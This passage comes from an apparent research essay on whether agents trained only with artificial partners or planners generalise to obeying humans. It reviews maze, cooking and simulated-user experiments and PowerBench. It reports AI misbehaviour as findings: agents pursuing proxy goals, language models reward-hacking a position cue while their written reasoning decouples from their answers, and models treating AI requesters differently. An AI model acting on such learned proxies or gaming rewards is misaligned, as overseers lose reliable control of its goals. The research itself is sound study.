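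One agent can also learn two proxies. The training method in these experiments gives each agent an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The CoinRun critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. After the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Inspecting the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer about what the agent was pursuing.

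### Agents that differ only in their random seed

The second maze experiment tested colour against shape. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the set-up behind that result. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so an agent that seemed to prefer the gem often couldn't see the line.

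The researchers built a simpler maze with pure colours and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent there took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first agent still preferred the gem. They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and which mazes it trains on. Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

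The agents receive a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid or both, and get the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a plain black background. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choices in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which grid an agent happened to rely on.

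This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, so that the line appeared only in the red grid, and expected them to prefer the same object. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and the researchers don't know why. They also trained 512 agents on a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

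Testing one trained version of Ngo's worker only shows how that version behaves. Designers might find that it obeys humans, then repeat the same training procedure with a new seed and get one that doesn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek give a similar warning about large models, which are too expensive to train hundreds of times.

### Conspicuous features and earlier goals

Chance only partly decides which goal is learned, because agents reliably favour some features over others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond in small mazes. Some agents had a single goal object and others had two, one after the other. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 possible pairs. Some of the objects had colours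 or shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

The agents were not trained to rank objects, but most of their choices were consistent with a ranking. Excluding near-ties, scores calculated from three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted about 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result. Crosses were the most conspicuous feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond pursued red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

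Brown and Young fitted a simple model to this behaviour. Let $\phi_g$ list the features of the training goal, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks, and let $\phi'$ do the same for another object. For an agent with no earlier preferences, the value of the second object is proportional to

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot M\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot M\phi_g},$$

where the matrix $M$ records how strongly training on one feature carries over to another. Its entries come from the behaviour of the agents, so $M$ measures how similar two objects are for this kind of network, which may not be how similar they look to a person. The entry for the cross shape with itself is about 8.9, against 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond shape. This is why the first agent generalised by shape and the second by colour. With 57 fitted numbers, the full model predicted which object an agent would prefer in about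 88% of clear cases, across 298 agents.

If something like this holds for the worker, whether it obeys the manager depends on how much she resembles the planners in the features its network picks up most strongly. The network may give a great deal of weight to the task number at the top of each message and very little to whether the sender is in charge of the job, which people would probably consider the important thing that a human manager and an artificial planner have in common.

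Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the old and new goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, which interfered with learning the new goal. For example, an agent that already pursued red diamonds came to value red more after training on red crosses, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

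Ngo argued from human evolution that motives formed in a long first stage of training would survive a later one. These results give this claim some experimental support, though the two stages here were equally long. They also suggest a problem with adding humans late in training. If the worker already responds to the message format, and the humans use the same format, the later training may mostly strengthen that response.

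The order of the stages had a real but fairly small effect. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted almost as well as the full model, while a version that considered only the last stage did much worse. Each agent had only one random seed, and all of them used convolutional networks, which other studies had already found to favour shape. These results therefore give little basis for expecting crosses, or even shapes, to matter elsewhere. General rules are scarce for language models too. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes choosing an architecture or training method for a given dataset as largely trial and error.

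### Whether the broad rule is simpler

One argument for expecting the worker to obey humans is that learning methods tend to produce simpler solutions. "Obey the instruction-giver" is simpler than "obey the instruction-giver if it is artificial", which adds a condition. By this argument, the worker should learn the broader rule, which includes people, unless something in training rewards the extra condition.

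In symbols, let $L(r \mid F)$ be the length of the shortest description of a rule $r$ in terms of the features $F$ that the agent already has. The argument assumes that

$$L(\text{giver} \mid F) < L(\text{giver and artificial} \mid F).$$

This is plausible if the agent has to build the narrow rule out of the broad one, but it doesn't have to. "Yellow" is one word in English, but for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents it was a combination of two grids, one red and one green, so many of them learned to look for just red or just green. Similarly, "whoever is in charge of this job" may be hard to assemble from what the worker observes in the simulation, while "a message that begins with a task number" is something it can observe directly, so the narrow rule could be the shorter one.

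A rule can leave humans out without mentioning them, so the argument is also wrong to assume that the worker needs a condition to exclude them. Two of the 512 agents trained on a white line did not prefer it to a yellow line, and these two colours differ only in the blue grid. These two agents had apparently learned to detect the line without using that grid, so they didn't need a rule against blue. A worker that never met a human could leave humans out just as easily, because its detector for instruction-givers was adjusted until it responded to planners, and nobody checked whether it responded to anything else.

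Varied training makes the broad rule more likely to be learned. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns to find information by its content and when it learns a shortcut based on position, which fails on new data. Their theory predicts a sharp switch from the shortcut to the general method as the training data becomes more diverse. Training with many different planners might similarly make shortcuts so unreliable that the worker more easily learns what an instruction is, although all the planners would still be artificial.

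The simplicity argument is therefore strongest if the worker already has a concept of an instruction-giver that includes people. Whether it would have one depends on where its concepts come from.

### Whether learners arrive at the same concepts

One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis. A few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume, are enough to predict how a gas will affect things at a distance, and the position of each molecule hardly matters. The hypothesis holds that most of the physical world allows such short summaries, that human concepts such as "tree" correspond to them, and that very different minds will find roughly the same ones. If "agent" and "instruction" are natural in this sense, the worker might learn them among artificial planners and recognise them at once on the building site.

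Human cultures offer some evidence against the strong version. Traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes entirely imaginary. The two groups had the same kind of brain and the same ocean, but they still had great trouble understanding each other's concepts. A defender can reply that the world offers a fixed stock of natural concepts and that people's purposes determine which ones they use, but this doesn't help the worker much. A creature that has never observed the Earth won't have a concept of trees, however natural that concept is, and an agent raised in a world without people has had no occasion to form a concept of them.

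In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in machine learning, the platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent things internally in more similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked whether the measured similarity was genuine. Larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions and used the score for the mismatched pairs as a baseline.

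Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models place the same items closest to one another, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for the best-matching layers can itself make the overall trend disappear, so they regard the wider claim as open.

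Agreement about which concepts are close to each other would be useful here, because the worker doesn't need to represent a human manager exactly as people do. It only needs to place her closer to its planners than to a passer-by or a piece of machinery. However, the models in these comparisons learned from photographs and text that people had made. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of the four language models it tested reliably grouped concepts on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms with different wording. That is more consistent with shared statistics about which words occur together than with a deeper common understanding. If shared data explains most of the agreement, we can infer little from it about an agent whose data came from a simulation.

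*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models are similar mainly in the early stages, where they process their input, and not in the later steps that lead to an action. It compares this with mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike across species but whose planning and movement systems differ greatly. Two agents could therefore see a human in much the same way but treat her quite differently.

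### Knowing what a human is

An agent can have a concept of humans without having a goal that refers to them. The agent in the keys game could recognise chests and opened them, but it still put the keys first. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) illustrate the distinction in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with an agent that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen next and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions help the agent plan more competently, but this can make outcomes worse if the scores are systematically wrong, because the agent is then planning towards the wrong goal.

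The difference between concepts and goals matters more now than it did in 2020, because the most capable systems acquire their concepts differently. Ngo's original workers would have learned whom to obey, and most of what they knew, in the simulation. Ngo and colleagues instead assume a large network that first goes through pretraining, in which it learns from a huge body of data, mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and then through reinforcement learning. By the time such a model gets its first reward, it has processed an enormous amount of text about people giving orders and AI systems carrying them out. It can also have a good deal of information about itself. When Ngo and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on questions about AI models' own design and training, it answered 85% of them correctly.

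Pretraining also changes the inductive bias. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) explains that a network's bias can come from the values it starts with as well as from its architecture, so earlier training can supply one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from one that starts from random values.

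For the worker, this removes a large part of the original worry. A pretrained worker would know what a manager is and understand orders in ordinary language, and it wouldn't be looking for an identity number. The people giving instructions in its training text are mostly human, so its concept of an instruction-giver very probably includes humans. This makes the simplicity argument much stronger, because the worker has the broad concept from the start and reinforcement learning may only have to attach obedience to it. Some researchers go further and think later training mainly selects among characters the model already knows from text, an idea called the persona selection model.

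Luck may also matter less. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured biases in reasoning and judgement in language models given the same further training with three different random seeds. The scores varied moderately between seeds, but averaging them revealed consistent patterns, which suggests that the seed affected the outputs more than the underlying biases. However, the experiment measured biases rather than goals, and three seeds are too few to rule out an outlier as rare as one in 512.

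The same knowledge also makes narrow rules easier to learn. A pretrained worker already has concepts of "human" and "AI", so "obey AI systems" and "obey while this is a simulation" become short rules too. If every planner in its later training is artificial, these rules still earn the same rewards as the broad one. Pretraining gives the worker a better starting point, but designers have to hope that later training doesn't move it.

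A language model can learn to follow a consistent cue even when every training example is correct. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with an accurate reward on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was in position A. The models learned to choose the position, and the habit carried over to kinds of questions they had not trained on. The reasoning they wrote out also stopped matching the answers they picked. Pretraining had taught them a great deal about the content of such questions, but they could earn the reward without using that knowledge.

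## Agents trained with artificial partners that then met humans

The agents in the maze and coin games worked alone. Other researchers have trained agents with artificial partners and then paired them with people or recordings of people, which is closer to the situation Ngo worries about. None of these experiments uses his planner and worker, and most measure how well the agent did a task rather than whom it obeyed. Interpreting the results therefore requires separating failures of skill, such as not understanding what a person wants, from cases of pursuing the wrong goal.

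### Following a human after training with bots

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes the sphere-following agent that Shah and colleagues later tested with a misleading partner. The team wanted an agent that could learn from a person in real time, even though no human had taken part in its training.

Every game accepted one order of the spheres and its reverse, so an agent that guessed the order of $n$ spheres had a $2/(n-1)!$ chance of being right, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. An agent trained without the scripted bot that led the way learned to avoid the spheres altogether. An agent trained with the bot but without the side task of predicting its position treated the bot as part of the background and scored nothing.

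To measure how much the agent gained from a leader, the team compared its scores with the leader present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), present for the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$) and absent ($A_{\text{solo}}$), and divided by the leader's own score $E$:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{E}\left(\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}}{2} - A_{\text{solo}}\right).$$

An agent that ignores its leader scores about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but can't find the route alone scores about 0.75, because it matches the leader's score when the leader stays and earns half of it when the leader leaves midway. An agent that follows perfectly and also remembers the route scores about 1.

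Live human testing throughout training was impractical, so a team member who knew the right order played each test task once, and the researchers replayed the recordings as the leader. Unlike a bot, the player needed a few seconds to get going and took a slightly different path on each lap. The agent still scored 0.85 on tasks with four spheres and no obstacles, and somewhat less with five spheres. It also kept visiting the spheres in the right order after the human disappeared.

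The agent learned to follow bots and could then follow a human too, and its senses help to explain why. It perceives its surroundings through beams that detect the type of object they hit. All avatars, the figures that players control, count as one type, so a human's avatar and a bot's look the same to it. The agent could still have learned to recognise bots by how they moved and follow only them, but it tolerated a wide range of movement. It could follow a bot even when the researchers made half of the bot's movements random, which never happened in training.

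This gives limited support to the reply made earlier on Ngo's behalf, that a worker may treat a person as one more planner if the person falls within the range of what it has learned to respond to. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed account of the same agent, acknowledges that the team tested the agent with only one human player, one of their own members, and so can't make statistical claims about people in general. The paper adds that finding a way between spheres leaves people little room to behave differently from one another. A recording also can't react to the agent or tell it to stop.

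### A leader it should have dropped

The agent followed a human it had never met, but it also kept following Shah and colleagues' misleading bot as the penalties accumulated. It appears to have learned the wrong goal, but the failure may be at least partly one of skill. In the larger worlds the agent could not find the right order by itself, so perhaps it followed the bot because it had no better option.

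The Cultural General Intelligence Team describes an episode in which a bot led the agent along the right route for the first half, then switched to a wrong one, and the agent followed. By then the agent had collected reward on the right route for 900 time steps. It could have continued without exploring, as it reliably did in other tests when the leader vanished. It was able to do the task but used its skills to stay with the leader instead. The team illustrates this with a single episode, so it is unclear how often the agent would do the same. When a bot led wrongly from the start and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone.

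The training had favoured this dependence on a leader. In a small world that never changed, an agent learned first to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the bot, trying out orders for itself and then completing the laps more efficiently than the bot did. The final agent never reached that last stage. An automatic curriculum made its worlds harder whenever its CT score rose above an upper threshold, and easier whenever the score fell below a lower one. This kept the agent in worlds where relying on the leader helped. That was reasonable for a team studying how agents learn from others, but it gave the agent little practice at managing without a leader.

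Bhoopchand and colleagues also examined the agent's memory and found one unit that tracked whether a leader was present and another that was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere had earned a reward. The first is a real example of the kind of detector that a worker might develop for its planners, though two units are not enough to identify a goal. It formed in an agent whose only leaders in training were scripted bots.

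The agent had met only near-perfect leaders in training, so the team was not surprised that it followed bad ones. The team proposed training with a wider range of leaders, including clumsy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to follow and when to rely on itself. Shah and colleagues repeat this proposal.

Learning to be selective could make the agent less likely to follow a human, because it would need some sign of a bad leader, and clumsiness is an obvious one. The human in the recording hesitated at the start and never repeated a path exactly, which a selective agent might treat as signs of incompetence. The commenter who imagined rivals shouting "bring food" from a tree had the same problem in mind. Ngo worried that the class of instruction-givers would be too narrow to include humans, but this agent's class of leaders was wide enough to include both a human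 and leaders that made it lose points.

### Template commands and human wording

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokrá and colleagues trained agents to carry out typed commands in a simulated room, then gave them commands that people had written.

In the harder of two tasks, the agent saw three movable objects, a bed and a tray, and received a command such as "Put a train on the bed". A program wrote all the training commands from a template, using only 19 different words. To collect human commands, the researchers showed people one red object and one white one, and told them to ask somebody, without mentioning the colours, to put the red object on the white one. People's commands contained 180 different words, many typing errors and some other mistakes, such as calling the train a tractor.

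One agent that had learned language only from templates carried out 99% of template commands but 36% of commands from humans. Placing objects at random succeeds 17% of the time. When the researchers kept the template but replaced both nouns with synonyms, the agent succeeded 3% of the time.

The best agent read its commands through BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. During training, the researchers gave each letter of its commands a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. The agent carried out 98% of template commands and 70% of human ones. Five people who tried the task with other people's commands succeeded on 69%, so the agent probably failed mostly where the command was ambiguous or wrong. Training with these typing errors raised the success rate of one agent without BERT from 42% to 56%, while a simple agent with BERT but no typing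 errors reached only 49%.

The other task was to find and lift one of two objects, so guessing would succeed half the time. Forty people named the objects, using 557 different words, compared with 82 in the templates. Agents trained without BERT or typing errors succeeded at most 61% or 66% of the time, depending on how they divided text into units. The best agent with BERT succeeded 76% of the time, about as often as people did.

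These were failures of skill. All the agents in a task trained with the same reward, and the ones that did well with human commands knew more about language or had more practice with misspelt words. There is little reason to think that the others understood the commands but pursued a different goal. The experiment also could not have revealed a preference for artificial instruction-givers, because the agent received only a line of text and could identify the writer only from the wording.

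The results show how much a worker trained only on a narrow language would struggle when it first worked with a human manager. They also suggest that pretraining on human text solves much of this problem.

### Cooking with a human partner

A partner who works alongside the agent makes different demands from one who gives it orders. Much of the research on working alongside a partner uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup.

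Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, note that an agent trained only by playing against itself (self-play) can still beat people at competitive games such as Go, because a human mistake only helps it. But in a cooperative game, a human mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, the agent makes a move that will earn both players 8 points if the human responds perfectly, but the human chooses badly and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

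Agents that train together can also settle on conventions that no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A reader of Ngo's proposal had worried about this kind of private code.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with copies of themselves and others within a population of agents. They also recorded people playing together, about 16 games for each kitchen layout, and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained another agent with this network as its partner. To test the agents, they trained a second imitation network on separate recordings and recruited real people.

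The agents that had trained only with other agents did far worse with the second imitation than with agents like themselves. They struggled to match even a network that copied human play. The agent that had trained with a human model did much better. It also did better with real people in most of the five layouts, significantly so in some, but its advantage was smaller than with the imitation.

Carroll and colleagues describe how such a failure can happen. A soup is ready, and the human is standing near both the soup and the dishes. The most efficient plan is for the human to fetch an onion for another pot while the agent serves the soup, but the human picks up a dish. An agent that expects perfect play keeps walking towards its own dishes, and both cooks end up doing the same job. The agent shares the human's goal of serving soup, but its model of its partner is wrong.

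Strouse and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this without human data by making the artificial partners more varied. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and with versions of them saved earlier in training, when they were less skilled. According to the Cultural General Intelligence Team, the resulting agents generalise well to human partners on the task they trained for. This is encouraging for Ngo's idea of using many planners, particularly because the partners differed in ability as well as style.

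*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a similar benefit from training with several conventions for sharing the work. In a test with 25 people in one ring-shaped kitchen, the agent trained this way, CoMeDi, was the only one of four to beat the average score of 3.25 that people got with an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant ($p = 0.045$). The paper attributes CoMeDi's success partly to discovering several conventions that people also use, and partly to coping better when a partner departed from them.

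*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure closer to a wrong goal. It adds tomatoes to the game. A human player might dislike onions and make only tomato soup, and a helpful partner would notice and join in. The agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ignored the human's choice and added onions to the tomatoes, making a mixed soup worth nothing.

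This agent may have been unable to recognise the human's plan, since few of its training partners would have had such a strong preference. Another possible explanation is that it had learned the goal "make onion soup" rather than "help with the soup my partner is making", but an agent that competently pursued onion soup would not keep spoiling pots, because a spoilt pot earns nothing for onion soup either. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, one could test between these explanations by giving the agent a little extra training with partners who strongly prefer tomatoes. If that quickly fixes the problem, the agent was already capable of helping, and a wrong goal becomes the more plausible explanation.

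Most Overcooked studies could not detect that an agent had the wrong goal, because the experimenters give the human the same goal as the agent. In *CooT* (2025), for example, each participant plays with seven agents in each of three layouts and is told to serve as many orders as possible. An agent whose only goal is to serve soup will look cooperative when its human partner has been told to pursue that goal too.

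### Assistants trained with simulated users

The same question now arises for language models, because developers often train and test AI assistants with simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. Usually the developer just tells a model to act like a user, which such models don't do very well. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between 146 people and AI assistants with 1,856 conversations between simulated users and AI assistants, on tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift. The simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work towards one step by step. The two groups also differed in how they gave feedback, how they worded their messages and how well they noticed false claims by the assistant.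 Some of these differences may be due to the assistants, since people talked to models from several companies and the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT series.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such differences affect the assistants that developers train this way. In reinforcement learning, the user is part of the assistant's environment, because the user's reply determines what the assistant sees next. If $o_t$ is the conversation up to the user's message number $t$, and $a_t$ is the assistant's answer, then

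$$o_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{user}}(\,\cdot \mid o_t, a_t).$$

A role-playing model gives predictable, cooperative replies, so $P_{\text{user}}$ is concentrated on a few tidy continuations. People skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. Moving an assistant from simulated users to people therefore shifts the distribution $P_{\text{user}}$, even if the task stays the same.

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant and varied only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a human. A second began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and a third used personality descriptions, such as being impatient. The last was the same underlying model trained on messages that people had written in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Two other language models scored each conversation,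 and their scores served as the reward. These judges were given the simulated user's goal, which the assistant had to work out.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw answers from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better answer and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making a total of at least 450 choices per pair.

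The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original, untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no clear preference for it. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the original (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing user (53.4% to 61.1%). This advantage is moderate, but the two trained assistants differed only in the artificial partner used in training.

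Suh and colleagues also ran a larger automated comparison on WildBench, where other language models judge the next answer in each of 1,024 real conversations. In a cross-simulator test, each assistant talked to simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the main results.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original, human judges | Wins against the original, WildBench | Score with simplest role-playing user | Score with fitted simulator | Score with a new fitted simulator |
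|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-playing user | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real opening messages | not tested | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-playing, personalities | not tested | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fitted to human messages | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The scores in the three columns are out of 100 and can be compared only within a column, because some simulators are easier to satisfy than others. When tested with the simplest role-playing user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5, and the one trained with the fitted simulator scored 88.7. A developer who tested only with the training partner would have seen a 20-point improvement and no reason to prefer either assistant. The gap grew to 9.6 points with the fitted simulator and was 9.8 points with a new simulator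 that the researchers had fitted to conversations from a later period and that none of the assistants had encountered.

The gap also grew during a conversation. When talking to the fitted simulator, an assistant trained with a role-playing user (the version with real opening messages) fell further behind at each turn, presumably because each awkward reply took the conversation further from anything in its training. It did not fall behind when talking to the kind of simulator it had trained with.

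Suh and colleagues suggest using such cross-simulator tests as a cheaper substitute for human ones, but the results in the table are a reason for caution. The cross-simulator test put the assistants in roughly the right order, but it overstated one improvement. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user scored 12 points higher than the original even when it talked to the fitted simulator, yet human participants saw almost no improvement and didn't prefer it. The tasks were not the same, and the scores came from language models, which may reward things that people don't care about.

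A more capable role-playing model did not help much. Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model behind the version with personalities with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On WildBench, the resulting assistants beat the original 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% before, and these differences were not significant. Making the fitted simulator larger did help. Assistants trained with versions of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, so nearly all the gain came at the largest size. The researchers argue that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user, while a larger model fitted to human messages reproduces them more accurately.

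WildBench somewhat favors the fitted simulator because its test conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The human study doesn't have this problem, but its assistants had only 3 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and its participants worked only on writing. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made the most difference for creative writing and no significant difference for mathematics or programming, so the result might not hold for tasks that have a correct answer. Suh and colleagues also point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training, and people may respond to the changed assistant in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

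More importantly for Ngo's question, the participants only chose the answer they preferred, and nobody gave an assistant an order that it had a reason to refuse. Their comments suggest that the assistant trained with the role-playing user was thorough and polished but often stiff, with too many bullet points. This could reflect a proxy goal, such as producing complete, well-organised drafts whatever the user wants, although people liked this assistant about as much as the original. It could equally be that the assistant had never learned to deal with vague or changeable users. I don't think the study shows which explanation is right, though lack of practice seems simpler.

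The study weakens one version of the worry, because the fitted simulator was as artificial as the others. An assistant can get better at working with humans by training with an entirely artificial partner, provided the partner behaves enough like a human. Carroll and colleagues had found much the same in a simulated kitchen seven years earlier. In both cases, though, the useful partner was a model of recorded human behaviour, so the training still relied indirectly on data from humans.

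### Failures of skill and failures of goal

Most of the failures with humans in these experiments were probably failures of skill. Hill and colleagues' agents could not understand the commands, and the self-play cooks could not predict their partners. The agent that spoilt the tomato soup and the assistant trained with a role-playing user are harder to classify. The sphere-following agent most clearly had the wrong goal, but the leader that misled it was a bot, and the agent followed the one human it met.

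None of these experiments found an agent that competently served artificial partners but refused to serve people, and they were unlikely to find one. The human always replaced an artificial partner from training, using the same kind of avatar or the same text box, and usually had the same aim. No artificial partner with a different aim was present. A worker that had learned "obey whoever holds the planner role" and one that had learned "obey anything that moves or types like a planner" would both have passed.

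The sphere world could provide a better test, because every game has two correct orders that earn the same reward. The Cultural General Intelligence Team used this to check that the agent was copying its leader. In 1,000 trials with a bot, every lap the agent completed correctly went in the bot's direction. Researchers could instead put a bot and a human in the same world and have them lead in opposite directions. The agent would earn the same reward by following either, so its choice would show which kind of leader it had learned to prefer.

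## How language models treat human and AI instruction-givers

Researchers can easily run a version of this comparison by sending a language model the same request, telling it that the request comes from either a person or another AI system, and checking whether the answer changes. If it never changed, there would be little reason to think that current models draw the distinction that worried Ngo. Several experiments from 2026 found that it does change. Models were sometimes less helpful or less honest towards an AI system, and sometimes gave it information that they would have withheld from a person.

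### Refusing an AI agent

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests for help in shifting power. In some requests, the user would gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, somebody else would lose power, or the user would gain power at somebody else's expense. Control requests, such as those for a cover story or an explanation of how a type of scam works, shifted no power but might still make a cautious assistant hesitate.

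The researchers then rewrote each request so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, changing as little else as possible. In one example, a person with a new doctorate wants sole control over the licensing terms of a country's largest open-access archive, which its contributors currently decide by vote. In the rewritten version, the user is a newly deployed AI research agent. The researchers dropped requests about health because an AI agent has no health to gain, leaving 504 requests about power and 192 controls.

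Another language model judged the answers. It counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no substantial help with what the user had asked for, including if it steered the user towards a different aim. Help that came with warnings did not count as a refusal. On a sample of 60 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 88% of the time, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. A second judge model counted fewer refusals overall, but agreed with the first on the direction of 71 out of 75 differences between versions of the power-grabbing requests. Only five of those 75 differences concerned AI agents.

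Martorell and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of a refusal are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio compares the odds for the two kinds of requester:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{human}}/(1-p_{\text{human}})},$$

where $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{human}}$ are the chances that a model refuses the AI agent and the human. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a model has a 20% chance of refusing a human, an odds ratio of 2 gives it a 33% chance of refusing an AI agent, not 40%.

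| Request | Refusals, human user | Refusals, AI agent | Odds ratio from these averages | Odds ratio for the same model and request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain power, nobody loses | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.59 | 2.01 |
| Make someone else lose power | 13.6% | 19.9% | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| Take power from someone else | 21.8% | 29.7% | 1.52 | 2.13 |
| Control, no power shifts | 20.3% | 23.3% | 1.19 | 1.43 |

The last column contains the published odds ratios. They are higher than the ratios calculated from the averages because they estimate how much the AI label changes the odds for a given model and request. Some models refuse far more than others, and some requests are almost never refused, so averaging across models and requests first makes the effect look smaller.

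The effect is moderate but very consistent. On requests about power, 23 of the 24 models refused the AI agent more often than the human. The difference was somewhat larger in more capable models, so these results show no sign that it disappears as models improve. However, Martorell and colleagues tested all the models with reasoning switched off and have not yet measured the bias with it on.

For Ngo's question, the control requests matter more than the requests for power. In the power requests, the AI agent wanted power for itself, not for the people it worked for. A model might reasonably help a person win a promotion but hesitate to help a program do the same, and that hesitation is not much like disobeying a legitimate instruction-giver. The control requests gave nobody power, and models still refused the AI agent slightly more often. But the label may change what even a control request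 means, since an AI agent that wants a cover story is arguably more alarming than a person who wants one. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the AI agent stated what it was and the human didn't. The researchers assumed that a model would take an unlabelled user for a person.

### Lying to an AI overseer

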